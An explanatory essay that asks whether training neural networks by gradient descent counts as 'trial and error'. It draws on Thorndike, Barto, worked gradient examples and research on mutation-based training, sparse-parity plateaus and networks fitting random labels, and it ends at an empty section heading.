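# Is gradient-based training trial and error? What the description gets right and what it misses about generalisation

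## What do people mean when they call machine learning trial and error?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples or experience rather than from step-by-step instructions written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and the strongest Go programs all use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable quantities. Training sets those quantities. Journalists often describe training as trial and error on a huge scale, and some researchers do too. Others describe it as generalisation, meaning that training finds structure in a limited set of examples, and this structure also holds for cases outside the set. Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on what "trial and error" means, and people use the phrase in different ways.

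### A network that labels photographs

For example, a program meant to label photographs "cat" or "not cat" receives each photograph as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A neural network turns this list into another list, here two numbers, one for each label, and the program chooses the label with the larger number.

Between input and output lies simple arithmetic in layers. The AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), explains it with a network small enough to draw, which has three input numbers (x1, x2, x3), two intermediate ones (h1, h2) and two outputs. The first intermediate number is a weighted sum of the inputs,

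h1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3,

except that a negative sum becomes zero. The second intermediate number has three weights of its own, and each output combines h1 and h2 in the same manner with two further weights. That makes ten weights in all. They are the network's parameters, and a different choice of the ten numbers gives a different function from photographs to labels. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them.

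Training usually starts from random weights, so the first labels are no better than guesses. Improving them requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, so the desired outputs are 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat", and the network produces 0.3 and 0.6. A simple loss adds the squared gaps, giving (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. A perfect answer would have a loss of zero. Training changes the weights slightly, many times, to reduce the loss on the examples. For neural networks, the changes nearly always come from the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the slopes on a small random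 batch of examples at each step.

A low loss on photographs that somebody has already labelled is of no use in itself. Someone with 1,000 labelled photographs might therefore train a network on 800 and keep the other 200 for testing. A program that simply stored the 800 photographs with their labels would make no mistakes on those, but it could only guess the labels of the other 200. A network that labels the 200 correctly generalises, which means it performs well on inputs it was not trained on.

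### Four uses of the phrase

In its loosest use, "trial and error" means little more than repetition. The subtitle of Quanta Magazine's 2024 explainer *What Is Machine Learning?* describes all forms of machine learning, including neural networks, as proceeding "by trial and error, one improvement at a time". The body of the article describes how one function computes the distance between the model's outputs and the desired result, and the training algorithm then nudges the parameters "in certain mathematical directions" that reduce the distance, before the cycle repeats. It uses the phrase "trial and error" only for reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal replaces examples of the desired result. According to the article, the branches all go "back and forth", but so does the schoolbook method for square roots, which repeatedly improves a guess by averaging it with the number divided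 by the guess, and does not depend on luck.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a much stronger version. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on AI, he described training as quintillions or more of "small random adjustments to the parameters" that improve performance on vast data sets. He had used the same sentence in Senate testimony that July, an extract of which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Read literally, this means that nothing guides an adjustment until its result is known. SGD does involve chance, in the starting weights and in the choice of examples for each batch, but once the weights and the batch are set, the adjustment is calculated. Russell was writing for legislators, and his main point does not depend on the word "random".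 It was that older AI systems were deliberately designed, component by component, and behaved largely predictably, while the inner workings of deep networks remain a mystery.

Cotra's text is more instructive, because it contains both the trial-and-error picture and the correction to it. She defines machine learning as a collection of techniques to search "for an algorithm that solves some task through trial-and-error". Her first example is Tic-Tac-Toe. Someone who plays badly could still list every possible strategy, play them all against each other, and keep the one that wins most often. This person needs a template for what a strategy looks like, but no insight into the game. In general, the method needs a space of candidate programs, a set of examples with a way of scoring each candidate on them, and a rule for moving through the space. The rule can be exhaustive, as in Tic-Tac-Toe, or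 local, which means starting with one candidate, trying small random tweaks until one does better, and repeating.

Cotra notes that random tweaks require too much computation for neural networks with billions of parameters. SGD improves on them by "intelligently calculating the most helpful perturbation". In a footnote, she reconciles this with her definition by calling the tries "implicit rather than explicit" and likening gradient descent to a shortcut for trying every small tweak at once. This is a fair description of the outcome, but it stretches the meaning of "tries", since nobody runs or scores the other tweaks. Her definition also covers linear regression, another of her examples, which fits a straight line to data points. A formula gives the best slope and intercept directly, so, as she remarks, there is no search in the conventional sense. A definition by trial and error that includes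 a method without trials describes what the method achieves but leaves open how it does so. Cotra uses this vocabulary because she finds machine learning closer to natural selection than to human learning and fears that words like "teach" mislead, though she qualifies this view and calls the question largely an empirical one.

Holden Karnofsky, whose blog Cold Takes published Cotra's supplement, uses "black-box trial-and-error" as a premise in an argument about AI risk, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* In his description, an AI system with a task tries something, at first "something pretty random". It receives information about how well its choice performed, "and/or what would've gotten a better result", and adjusts itself to do more of what works well. After enough tries it is good at the task, but nobody really knows how or why, which is the "black-box" part. An accompanying drawing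 shows a network that chooses between theories of what it should be doing and drops one for the next when it gets a thumbs-down.

Karnofsky calls all this radically oversimplified, so there is little to gain from criticising the details. But his "and/or" joins two different kinds of information. A pupil whose essay gets four marks out of ten learns how well the attempt performed, while a pupil whose essay comes back with every sentence corrected learns what would have been better. Cold Takes counts either as trial and error, but its drawing shows only the equivalent of the mark. The difference between the mark and the corrections is the oldest point of dispute about the phrase.

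### From Thorndike's cats to the reward signal

The scientific sense of "trial and error" goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who ran experiments in the 1890s on how cats learn (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*). A cat was shut in a box and had to find the action, such as turning a button, that opened the door and let it out to food. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated his conclusion as the law of effect. Of several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", so they are more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. If the door opened one second after the cat turned the button, the habit would form quickly, but if it opened after five hundred seconds, the habit would almost certainly never form. The cat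 finds out only whether the door opened, not which movement it should have made instead.

Thorndike's own account differs from the popular image in two ways. He denied that the animal's first responses are random. An animal in difficulty does whatever its inherited and acquired nature has connected with that kind of difficulty, and relief then strengthens one of these responses. He also added a "law of assimilation or analogy", on which a new situation may call up a response the animal has already connected with a similar one, so a cat that has learned one box does not start from nothing in the next. The theory of trial and error therefore included some generalisation from the start, though only as an accessory to its main law.

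The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who built on Thorndike's work and trained rats with rewards, rejected the phrase. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty* quotes a passage in which he complained that textbooks kept describing his work as trial-and-error learning. He objected that an animal need not be trying to do anything, and said his rats "learned from their successes".

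Researchers extended the idea of trial and error from animals to machines early on. Andrew Barto, a computer scientist whose work with Richard Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning, recalls an example in his history of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019). In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". Whenever the machine reached a configuration for which it had no determined action, it would choose one at random and record the choice tentatively. A pain stimulus cancelled all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. This is trial and error in the full sense, because the machine tries actions at random and uses two-valued feedback to decide which to keep.

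When Barto and his colleagues went through the early literature in the late 1970s, they were surprised to find that genuine trial-and-error learning had largely disappeared from machine learning, although researchers believed they were studying it. Most were studying supervised learning, which is learning from examples with the right answer attached, as with the labelled photographs. Barto insists that "trial-and-error learning is not the same as error-correction learning", because the two use different kinds of feedback.

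In the earlier photograph example, the network produced 0.3 and 0.6 where the label required 1 and 0. The error is a pair of signed numbers that give it a direction, since the first output is 0.7 too low and the second is 0.6 too high. Evaluative feedback would be only a grade, such as the word "wrong" or the number 0.85 with no indication of where it came from. The grade alone would not show which output to raise, so the learner would have to vary its outputs and compare the grades. In an earlier book chapter on learning in the brain, *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) similarly writes that evaluative feedback is sometimes the magnitude of an error vector but lacks the "directional information" that the vector itself contains.

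Barto calls reinforcement learning selectional, like evolution, and supervised learning instructional. A selectional method must generate a variety of alternatives and try them, because it has no other way to find out which are good. In supervised learning, the label gives the desired output.

Barto's use of the name has changed. In the 1995 chapter he grants that learning with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a gradient through a network's layers, is "a kind of trial-and-error learning", since the network produces an output, receives an error and adjusts. He adds that it differs from the kind Thorndike had in mind, which he prefers to call "generate-and-test" because the older phrase invites confusion. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, calls learning from evaluations trial and error and adds in brackets that one should not confuse it with error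 correction. The 2019 article draws the same line. The distinction between the two kinds of learning is the same in all three texts, and the only change is whether "trial and error" also covers error correction. The 1995 sentence is therefore not evidence that Barto regards gradient descent as Thorndike's kind of learning.

The confusion dates back to at least 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff presented ADALINE, an early network that learned from labelled examples. They compared the procedure to a boss looking for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", then defined the error signal as a gradient. Barto suspects that the word "error" caused the confusion. In Thorndike's kind of learning it means an evaluation or a test, while in supervised learning it means the measured difference between the system's output and the correct output.

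Real trial and error can still involve very sophisticated choices about what to try next. Barto requires only that a trial be "blind", by which he means that its outcome is not completely known beforehand. The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, whom Barto cites on how people acquire motor skills, thought that each attempt at a movement draws on what earlier attempts revealed about "how and where the next step must be taken". A trial can be more or less blind, and choosing at random is only one way to make it blind.

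A problem may still require trial and error when the target is known. Barto describes a simulated arm that has to reach a given point, controlled by a network whose six outputs set the shape of the forces on the joints. After a failed reach, one can measure exactly how far and in which direction the hand missed, but without a model of the arm, one can't convert that error in position into corrections to the force parameters. Lipitkas and colleagues (1993) therefore gave the network only a score for each movement. The network added random variation to its outputs, and the learning rule shifted its weights towards variations that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Which of the two kinds of learning applies therefore depends on whether the error can be converted into corrections to the quantities that the learner can change. In the photograph network it can, because every step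 from the weights to the loss is arithmetic that one can differentiate.

### Learning as generalisation

The other description of machine learning starts from its result. Tom Mitchell (1979), in *An analysis of generalization as search problem*, defined concept learning as "forming a general description of a class of objects" from some members of the class and some non-members. This definition doesn't mention attempts or rewards. Under it, a program has learned "cat" when it has a description that covers cats in general, including cats that were not among its examples.

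Neural network researchers were already interested in generalisation in the 1950s. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from rewards, and so by trial and error in Barto's strict sense. Barto reports that, near the end of their paper, they hoped such methods would lead to systems capable of "classification and generalizations". Their second paper, a year later, dealt only with these topics. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron and the ADALINE followed, and both used error correction to learn to classify patterns. Researchers who cared about generalisation thus moved away from trial and error, because they could study generalisation without it. That may have helped to create the impression that the two exclude each other.

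Mitchell's report contradicts the impression its title gives. He defines the task as generalisation and then proposes viewing it as a search problem. He sorts existing programs by their search strategies, and compares what the strategies can do and how much computation they need. The analysis reached a wider readership in 1982 as a journal article with an even shorter title, *Generalization as Search*.

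A toy case shows how the two fit together. Suppose animals differ only in their ears, which are pointed or round, and their tails, which are long or short. A description of a cat specifies the ears as pointed, round or any, and the tail as long, short or any, so there are nine possible descriptions. The first example is a cat with pointed ears and a long tail. The second is an animal with round ears and a long tail that is not a cat. A program can go through the nine descriptions one by one and discard each one that misclassifies an example. This is plain trial and error, with no foresight. The two descriptions that survive are "pointed ears and a long tail" and "pointed ears and any tail".

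The first surviving description covers only the cat already seen. The second is a generalisation in Mitchell's sense, because it also classes as a cat a short-tailed animal with pointed ears, which appeared in neither example. Both descriptions fit the two examples perfectly, so checking them against those examples again cannot separate them. A blind search can therefore end in a general rule, but whether it does depends on which descriptions the program can express and what it does when several fit. Saying only that the program "searched until something worked" leaves out these two factors, which determine how it will treat new cases.

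The simulated arm learned by trial and error in the strict sense, and it also generalised. Barto reports that after a few thousand scored movements, it reached with reasonable accuracy between new pairs of starting and target positions as well as between those it had practised. The two descriptions are compatible because "search" describes how a system got its parameters, while "generalisation" describes how it behaves on inputs it has not met.

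### Four claims in one phrase

The remaining disagreement is about several narrower claims that the phrase "trial and error" tends to imply together. Each should have its own name because it can be true or false independently of the others.

The proposal claim is that training tries changes without knowing beforehand which will help. Russell asserts this outright when he writes of "small random adjustments". Cotra denies it for gradient descent in her main text but keeps a weaker form of it in her footnote about implicit tries.

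The feedback claim is that training provides information only about how well each attempt did, not about how it should have differed. This is true of Thorndike's cats and Turing's pleasure-pain machine, but on Barto's analysis it is false of a network that learns from labelled photographs.

The selection claim is about cases where more than one answer fits, as with the two surviving descriptions of a cat. A large network can typically get every training example right with many different settings of its weights. A network that does so is a fitting network (the technical literature says that it interpolates the data). The selection claim is that, among fitting networks, training does not favour those that generalise. People rarely state this openly, but they imply it when they describe training as a search for whatever scores well on the examples, without saying more.

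The content claim is that what a trained network keeps is the particular behaviour that was tested and worked. Turing's machine fits this exactly, because its memory consists of past choices that pleasure made permanent. Karnofsky's phrase about doing more of what works well expresses the same claim, at least if "what works" refers to particular actions. If it refers to a general way of producing actions, the claim is different and much weaker.

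Evidence about one of these claims often doesn't settle the others. For the arm, the proposal and feedback claims both hold, but the content claim fails because the network could make movements it had never practised. Conversely, a procedure could calculate every step from exact corrections, without guessing, and still end up with a table of 800 photographs and their labels.

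## How does a gradient step differ from trying a change and keeping it if it helps?

The proposal claim and the feedback claim both concern what happens when training changes the weights once. A network with only two weights is enough to test them, and it is small enough for the arithmetic to be done by hand. The first weight multiplies the input and the second weight multiplies the result, so

prediction = w2 × w1 × x.

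Suppose there is one training example, with x = 1 and a target of 6, and the weights start at w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. The prediction is then 2. The error is the prediction minus the target, which is −4, and the loss is half the squared error, which is 8.

### One step by hand

If w2 increases by a tiny amount, the prediction increases by the same amount, because w1 × x = 1. The loss changes by the error times the change in the prediction, because the derivative of half the squared error is the error itself. The slope for w2 is therefore −4 × 1 = −4. A tiny increase in w1 raises the prediction by twice as much, because w2 doubles it, so the slope for w1 is −4 × 2 = −8. Both slopes are negative, so a tiny increase in either weight lowers the loss.

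Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from that slope's weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, w1 rises by 0.4 to 1.4 and w2 rises by 0.2 to 2.2. The new prediction is 3.08 and the loss is about 4.26. A second step, with slopes recalculated at the new weights, brings the loss to about 1.73.

A procedure that tries changes and keeps the helpful ones might raise w1 by 0.4 and lower w2 by 0.2 in the same network, run it again, find a loss of about 6.06 and keep the change. It might instead lower w1 by 0.4 and raise w2 by 0.2, find a loss of about 10.95 and undo the change. Either way, it gets only one number per trial, so it can't tell from the drop from 8 to 6.06 that raising w1 helped while lowering w2 did harm. It would need further trials to separate the two effects.

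The feedback claim is false for this example. The loss of 8 corresponds to the mark on the pupil's essay, and the slopes of −8 and −4 correspond to the corrections. The gradient calculation starts from the signed error of −4 and doesn't use the loss of 8.

The slopes give the direction in which to move each weight, and an estimate of how much the loss will fall, before any change is tried. If the slopes stayed constant, the step would lower the loss by 0.05 × (8² + 4²) = 4, from 8 to 4. The loss actually falls to 4.26 because the slopes change as the weights move. Barto calls a trial blind when its outcome is not completely known beforehand, and by that standard a gradient step is slightly blind. Longer steps are blinder. A learning rate of 0.5 would take the weights to 5 and 4, the prediction to 20 and the loss to 98. Ordinary gradient descent would keep those weights and calculate the next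 step from there, because it never compares the loss before and after a step.

People do use trial and error to choose the learning rate and many other settings. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error". They also stress that the training process itself is explicit, since anyone can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way. The trial and error they describe consists of researchers comparing training recipes, while each gradient step within a recipe is a calculation.

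### What all the slopes cost

With two weights, one could find the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again. With a billion weights, that would take a billion extra runs for a single step. Backpropagation avoids this by reusing intermediate results. In the two-weight network, for example, the error of −4 appears in both slopes, so backpropagation calculates it only once.

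The saving is greater in a longer chain, such as w4 × w3 × w2 × w1 × x. The slope for w4 is the error times the number that entered w4. The slope for w3 is the error times w4, times the number that entered w3. The slope for w2 is the error times w4 times w3, times the number that entered w2. We can therefore compute all the slopes from a single running product, which starts as the error at the output and is multiplied by one more weight at each layer on the way back. In a real network each layer has many units, so the running product becomes a list with one number per unit, but the order of work is the same. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) credits the method to Linnainmaa in 1970 and to Rumelhart and colleagues in 1985.

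Each arithmetic operation in the forward run has a small, fixed number of matching operations in the backward sweep, so the total computation is a fixed multiple of that needed to run the network, whatever the number of weights. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), this multiple is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, whereas working from input to output takes about n times as much computation for n weights. *DiffSharp* (2015), a paper on a software library for such calculations, reports a test on a standard physics formula in which the measured multiple approached 2 as the number of variables grew. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the general result to an observation by Phil Wolfe and gives its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. The drawback is memory use, because the backward sweep needs the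 intermediate values from the forward run, which the computer must either store or recalculate.

With roughly the computation needed for three runs of the network, backpropagation calculates what we would otherwise have to learn by trying a billion separate nudges to the weights.

### Choosing the direction at random

A procedure that doesn't use slopes has to choose its direction some other way. The simplest is to change all the weights at once by random amounts. In high dimensions, nearly all such changes are almost at right angles to the gradient. A direction in a space of n weights can be written as n numbers whose squares add up to 1. If the direction is random, each square averages 1/n, so each number is typically about 1/√n in size. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along the gradient, the number for that axis is the cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient.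 For a million weights, the size of this cosine is typically about 0.001.

A short random step therefore changes the loss by only about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of equal length, and it raises the loss as often as it lowers it. The overall disadvantage is greater than a factor of √n. If the loss is shaped like a round bowl, equally curved in all directions, the slope along a random line through the current point is about 1/√n as steep as the slope along the gradient. The lowest point on that line is also about 1/√n as far away, so the best step along it lowers the loss by about 1/n as much as the best step along the gradient.

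Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that methods using only values of the function "usually need at most n times more iterations" than standard gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. The result applies to convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips to get stuck in. Their basic method picks a random direction, measures the slope along it, and moves in proportion to that slope. Averaged over all directions, these moves point exactly along the gradient. Nesterov (2011), in a working paper with the same title, explains the factor of n. The average squared length of a single random estimate can be up to n + 4 times that of the gradient, so the method must take much smaller steps to limit sideways motion.

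The factor n is an upper bound for convex functions, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Nesterov also gives some bounds for non-convex functions, but they concern how fast the slopes shrink towards zero, not whether the method finds a good network. The actual slowdown can be much smaller than n when only a few combinations of weights matter to the loss. Researchers have used evolution strategies, which perturb weights at random, even on large language models. For training from scratch, however, the theory explains why gradients took over. Nesterov writes that the discovery in the early 1980s of a way to compute gradients automatically with little computation seemed to destroy "the last arguments" for doing without them. Interest in gradient-free methods later returned, partly for practical reasons, such as old software that returns only a function's value and cannot easily be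 rewritten to return slopes.

### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

The best case for the trial-and-error picture comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020). In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, they studied a procedure that fits the proposal and feedback claims exactly. At each step, it adds an independent random number to every weight in a network and keeps the changes only if the loss does not rise. They proved that, as these changes become very small, the procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise added.

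The reason is a matter of symmetry. The mutations are equally likely in every direction, so on average they cancel out. The acceptance rule removes the half that leads uphill. In the half that remains, the sideways parts still cancel, and what is left over on average points straight downhill. If σ is the typical size of the random change to one weight, the average movement per step is

−(σ / √(2π)) × gradient / (length of gradient).

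This is a form of gradient descent in which every step has the same length, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also consider a milder rule from physics, which sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss, but is less likely to do so the larger the rise. Under this rule, the average movement is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 independent mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. In another, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging 100 mutation runs gave practically the same network as gradient descent, weight by weight. They point out that because the correspondence covers the weights themselves, the resulting networks must also generalise in the same way.

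A procedure that tries changes blindly and measures only whether each one helped can produce the same kind of network as one that calculates every step. So even if gradient descent is not trial and error, trial and error might still be able to produce a network that generalises.

The equivalence holds for the average of many runs, or for one run with a lot of noise. In the network with 7,489 weights, the formulas imply that the random part of a single step is about 150 times as long as the systematic part. With the milder acceptance rule, individual runs bore little resemblance to the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did resemble it. The equivalence also requires small mutations. Larger ones can still produce learning, but along a different path, and very large ones prevent learning within any practical time.

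The theory also ignores how much computation each procedure needs, since it rescales time to compare them. For the 90-weight network, ten mutations counted as one step of gradient descent, and the gradient steps were very small. *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2022) makes a more practical comparison on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with 13,002 weights, trained for 100,000 passes through the training images, reached about 95% accuracy on test images with mutation and about 96% with gradient descent. Gradient descent reached its accuracy faster and worked over a broader range of step sizes, although each of its passes took more computation.

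Mutations still worked in larger networks. On a sine-curve task, Whitelam and colleagues increased the number of weights about ten-thousandfold, to roughly a million, and the share of mutations accepted fell only about tenfold. That share fell much more sharply as the loss decreased, because few changes of a given size still improve a nearly trained network. They found gradient methods considerably faster for networks with tens of millions of weights. Mutation had an advantage on some very deep networks and simple recurrent ones (networks that feed their own outputs back in), where the gradients were too small or too large to use. Modern architectures largely avoid that problem by design.

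### Chance in stochastic gradient descent

A batch of examples in SGD is not a kind of trial, even though the batches and the starting weights are random. A second training example for the two-weight network shows why. Suppose this example also has x = 1 but a target of 1. At the original weights, the prediction of 2 is too high by 1, and the slopes are 2 for w1 and 1 for w2. The slopes for the average loss over both examples are halfway between the slopes for each example, at −3 and −1.5.

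If SGD draws the second example, it lowers w1 to 0.9 and w2 to 1.95. The loss on that example falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, but the loss on the other rises from 8 to about 9.01, so the average rises from 4.25 to about 4.65. A procedure that kept only helpful changes would undo this step, but SGD keeps it and draws another example. The method works because the slopes from random batches are right on average. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact in its analysis, where the expected gradient of a random batch equals the gradient over all possible examples.

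SGD is therefore more like an opinion poll than a process that makes random changes and discards those that don't help. Each step uses a small sample of the data to make a noisy estimate of the gradient, and larger samples or more steps average out the noise. Russell's phrase "small random adjustments" leaves out the systematic part of the adjustments, which is the reason for making them.

The noise could still act as a random search, moving the weights around until they happen to reach a region where the gradient leads down to a solution. If so, the loss would stay flat for a long time and then suddenly drop, as it sometimes does in training.

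### Long plateaus and sudden success

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on a task that seems well suited to blind search. The task is like predicting whether a lamp is on from the positions of n switches. Only k of the switches are connected to the lamp, and flipping any one of them toggles it, whatever the positions of the others. The learner sees random settings of all the switches with the resulting state of the lamp, and has to predict the state for new settings. If each switch position and the lamp's state are written as +1 or −1, the lamp's state is the product of the values of the k connected switches. Computer scientists call this a sparse parity.

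The problem is hard because a learner that correctly identifies two of the three switches but gets the third wrong still predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip. With 50 switches of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and the accuracy of a wrong guess gives no hint about which of its switches are right. A few dozen examples would contain enough information to identify the right set, but finding it takes a lot of computation. When k of n switches matter, gradient descent with a constant level of noise provably needs a number of computational steps that grows at least like n raised to a multiple of k, on any architecture.

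Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on the task, from a single specially designed unit to ordinary two-layer networks with up to 1,000 hidden units. They used 10, 20 or 30 switches with two, three or four relevant ones, and batches of between one and 1,024 examples. In every combination there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy, in no more than 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also succeeded but were less reliable with small batches. For almost all the architectures the error stayed near chance for most of the run and then dropped abruptly. (A related delay, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones, is known as grokking.)

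The number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, close to the theoretical minimum. A search through all sets of k switches would also take about that long, so the running time alone doesn't show whether training was trial and error. But nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured small sets of switches, and the probability that a random starting network is close to the right answer shrinks exponentially in n, so random wandering through the weights should have taken far longer.

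The distribution of finishing times is stronger evidence against random search. In a random search, the first guess is as likely to be right as any later one, so some runs should succeed almost at once. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no early successes. When they started several runs from the same weights but fed them different random batches, the runs finished at similar times. If the runs had succeeded through chance hits during training, different batches should have led to different finishing times. Widening the network beyond a certain point also brought hardly any speed-up, whereas a random search should keep getting faster with more searchers.

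We can work out what happens during the plateau for a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose all its weights start at 1 and the loss rewards outputs that agree with the label. For five switches of which two matter, the formula in Barak and colleagues gives an exact slope of −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. So from the first step, gradient descent uses information that the accuracy does not contain, raising the relevant weights and lowering the rest. It does this even though no weights would let this unit represent the right answer.

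As n and k grow, the difference between the two kinds of slope shrinks roughly like 1 over n to the power (k − 1)/2. With small batches, sampling noise is much larger than this difference. But the noise changes direction from step to step while the difference persists, so over many steps the relevant weights outgrow the others. Barak and colleagues tracked this build-up by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The distance grew throughout the plateau, and its growth clearly differed from that seen when training on meaningless labels.

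They also proved that a plateau can occur with no randomness in training, so the sudden improvement that follows need not be a lucky find. They divided the switches into k equal groups with one relevant switch in each, and used a network that multiplies k weighted sums, one per group. All weights start at 1, and training follows the exact gradient over all possible inputs. With three groups, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three stay equal by symmetry, so each weight w grows at a rate of w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If there are 100 switches per group, the 99 irrelevant ones add up to a sum of typical size 10 on a random input. The relevant weight is too small to stand out against this sum for about nine tenths of the time, and then quickly outgrows it. They proved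 that with three or more groups, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

These results come from small, artificial problems. The proof for standard two-layer networks requires very large batches and specially chosen starting weights, and Barak and colleagues found that running times exceeded the original trend on larger problems. The results still show that a flat loss followed by sudden success is not in itself a sign of blind search.

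Luck matters more when examples are scarce. In the follow-up by Edelman and colleagues, the network reuses a fixed set of examples instead of receiving fresh ones at every step. Some hidden units happen to start with random weights that make the relevant switches easier to detect, and these units can learn from fewer examples than the rest. A wider network contains more such units, so in the experiments extra width could make up for having fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues describe width as a "parallel search" and prove that data, width, training time and luck can partly replace one another. Their account supports a modest version of the trial-and-error picture, in which the random starting weights amount to many guesses made at once. These guesses are all made before the first step, and gradient descent then strengthens the units that started with favourable weights.

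### Gradients without information

Gradient descent can only use a signal that the slopes contain. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) allowed any subset of the d switches to be connected to the lamp, rather than only a few, so typically about half of them mattered. The network was large enough to represent every possible answer, but training got harder as d increased, and at around 30 switches it made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time. Barak and colleagues' networks had solved problems with 30 switches of which no more than four mattered. There are 27,405 ways to choose four switches out of 30, but more than a billion ways to choose any subset.

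Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the failure by measuring how much the gradient depends on which subset is the right one. They fix the weights, calculate the gradient for each of the 2^d possible subsets, and measure the variance of these gradients. For parities the variance is at most G²/2^d, where G depends on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At d = 30 the gradients for a billion different subsets are nearly identical. The backward sweep still computes an exact slope for every weight, but the slopes would have been almost the same if the lamp had been wired differently. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not remove the problem.

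On such tasks, gradient descent has little or no advantage over trying the possibilities one by one. The proposal claim is still literally false, because the procedure calculates its steps, but it is nearly true in practice, because the calculation gives almost no indication of which changes will help. If the labels contain no errors, the examples hold enough information for a computer to find the relevant switches quickly. It can treat the examples as a system of equations and solve it with the elimination method taught in school, which is neither gradient descent nor trial and error.

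*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that nearly identical gradients make it very plausible that SGD cannot learn random parities, but do not prove it. The bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, but a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the answer from the gradients on individual examples. The formal impossibility results assume some error in each gradient, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an error far below a computer's rounding precision is enough.

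Another of their experiments shows that the type of feedback can determine whether a task is learnable. Each input was a set of k small images, each containing a straight line that sloped up or down. The label depended on whether the number of lines sloping in one direction was odd or even. When the network received only this final label, training became much slower as k grew, until it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. When the researchers also supplied the correct slope direction for each image, 2,500 steps were enough. Both versions used gradient descent, but the gradient pointed towards the solution only when the network received the additional labels. Barak and colleagues leave open how often ordinary tasks such as language or programming contain hidden subproblems of the harder kind.

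## Why can a network that merely fits its examples be right about new ones?

Gradient descent and blind mutation can both produce a network that labels every training example correctly, but that by itself does not explain why the network should also be right about new photographs. If many different networks fit the examples and training favours none of them, as the selection claim assumes, a good result on new photographs looks like luck.

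### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network's perfect fit to its training examples is little evidence that it will be right about new ones. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the correct labels and once on labels chosen at random. Their main data set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With random labels, one photograph of a cat may be labelled a ship and another a frog, so nothing in the pictures predicts the label.

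One network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs whether their labels were correct or random. On new photographs it scored 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. The network and training settings were the same in both cases, and the random labels made training longer by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks even fitted labels attached to images of pure noise.

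The experiment undermined both versions of the usual explanation for generalisation, which was that something stops a network from simply storing its examples. One version was that the network can express too few functions. The other was that training includes regularisation, meaning devices that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. But a network that can fit random labels can store its examples, and the 85.75% came from training without any of the usual regularisers. Adding two common ones raised it only to 89.05%.

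The description "adjusting until everything fits" applies equally well to both runs, although only one produced a useful classifier. The difference must come from the data, or from how the data and the network match. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but the error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### The counting bound

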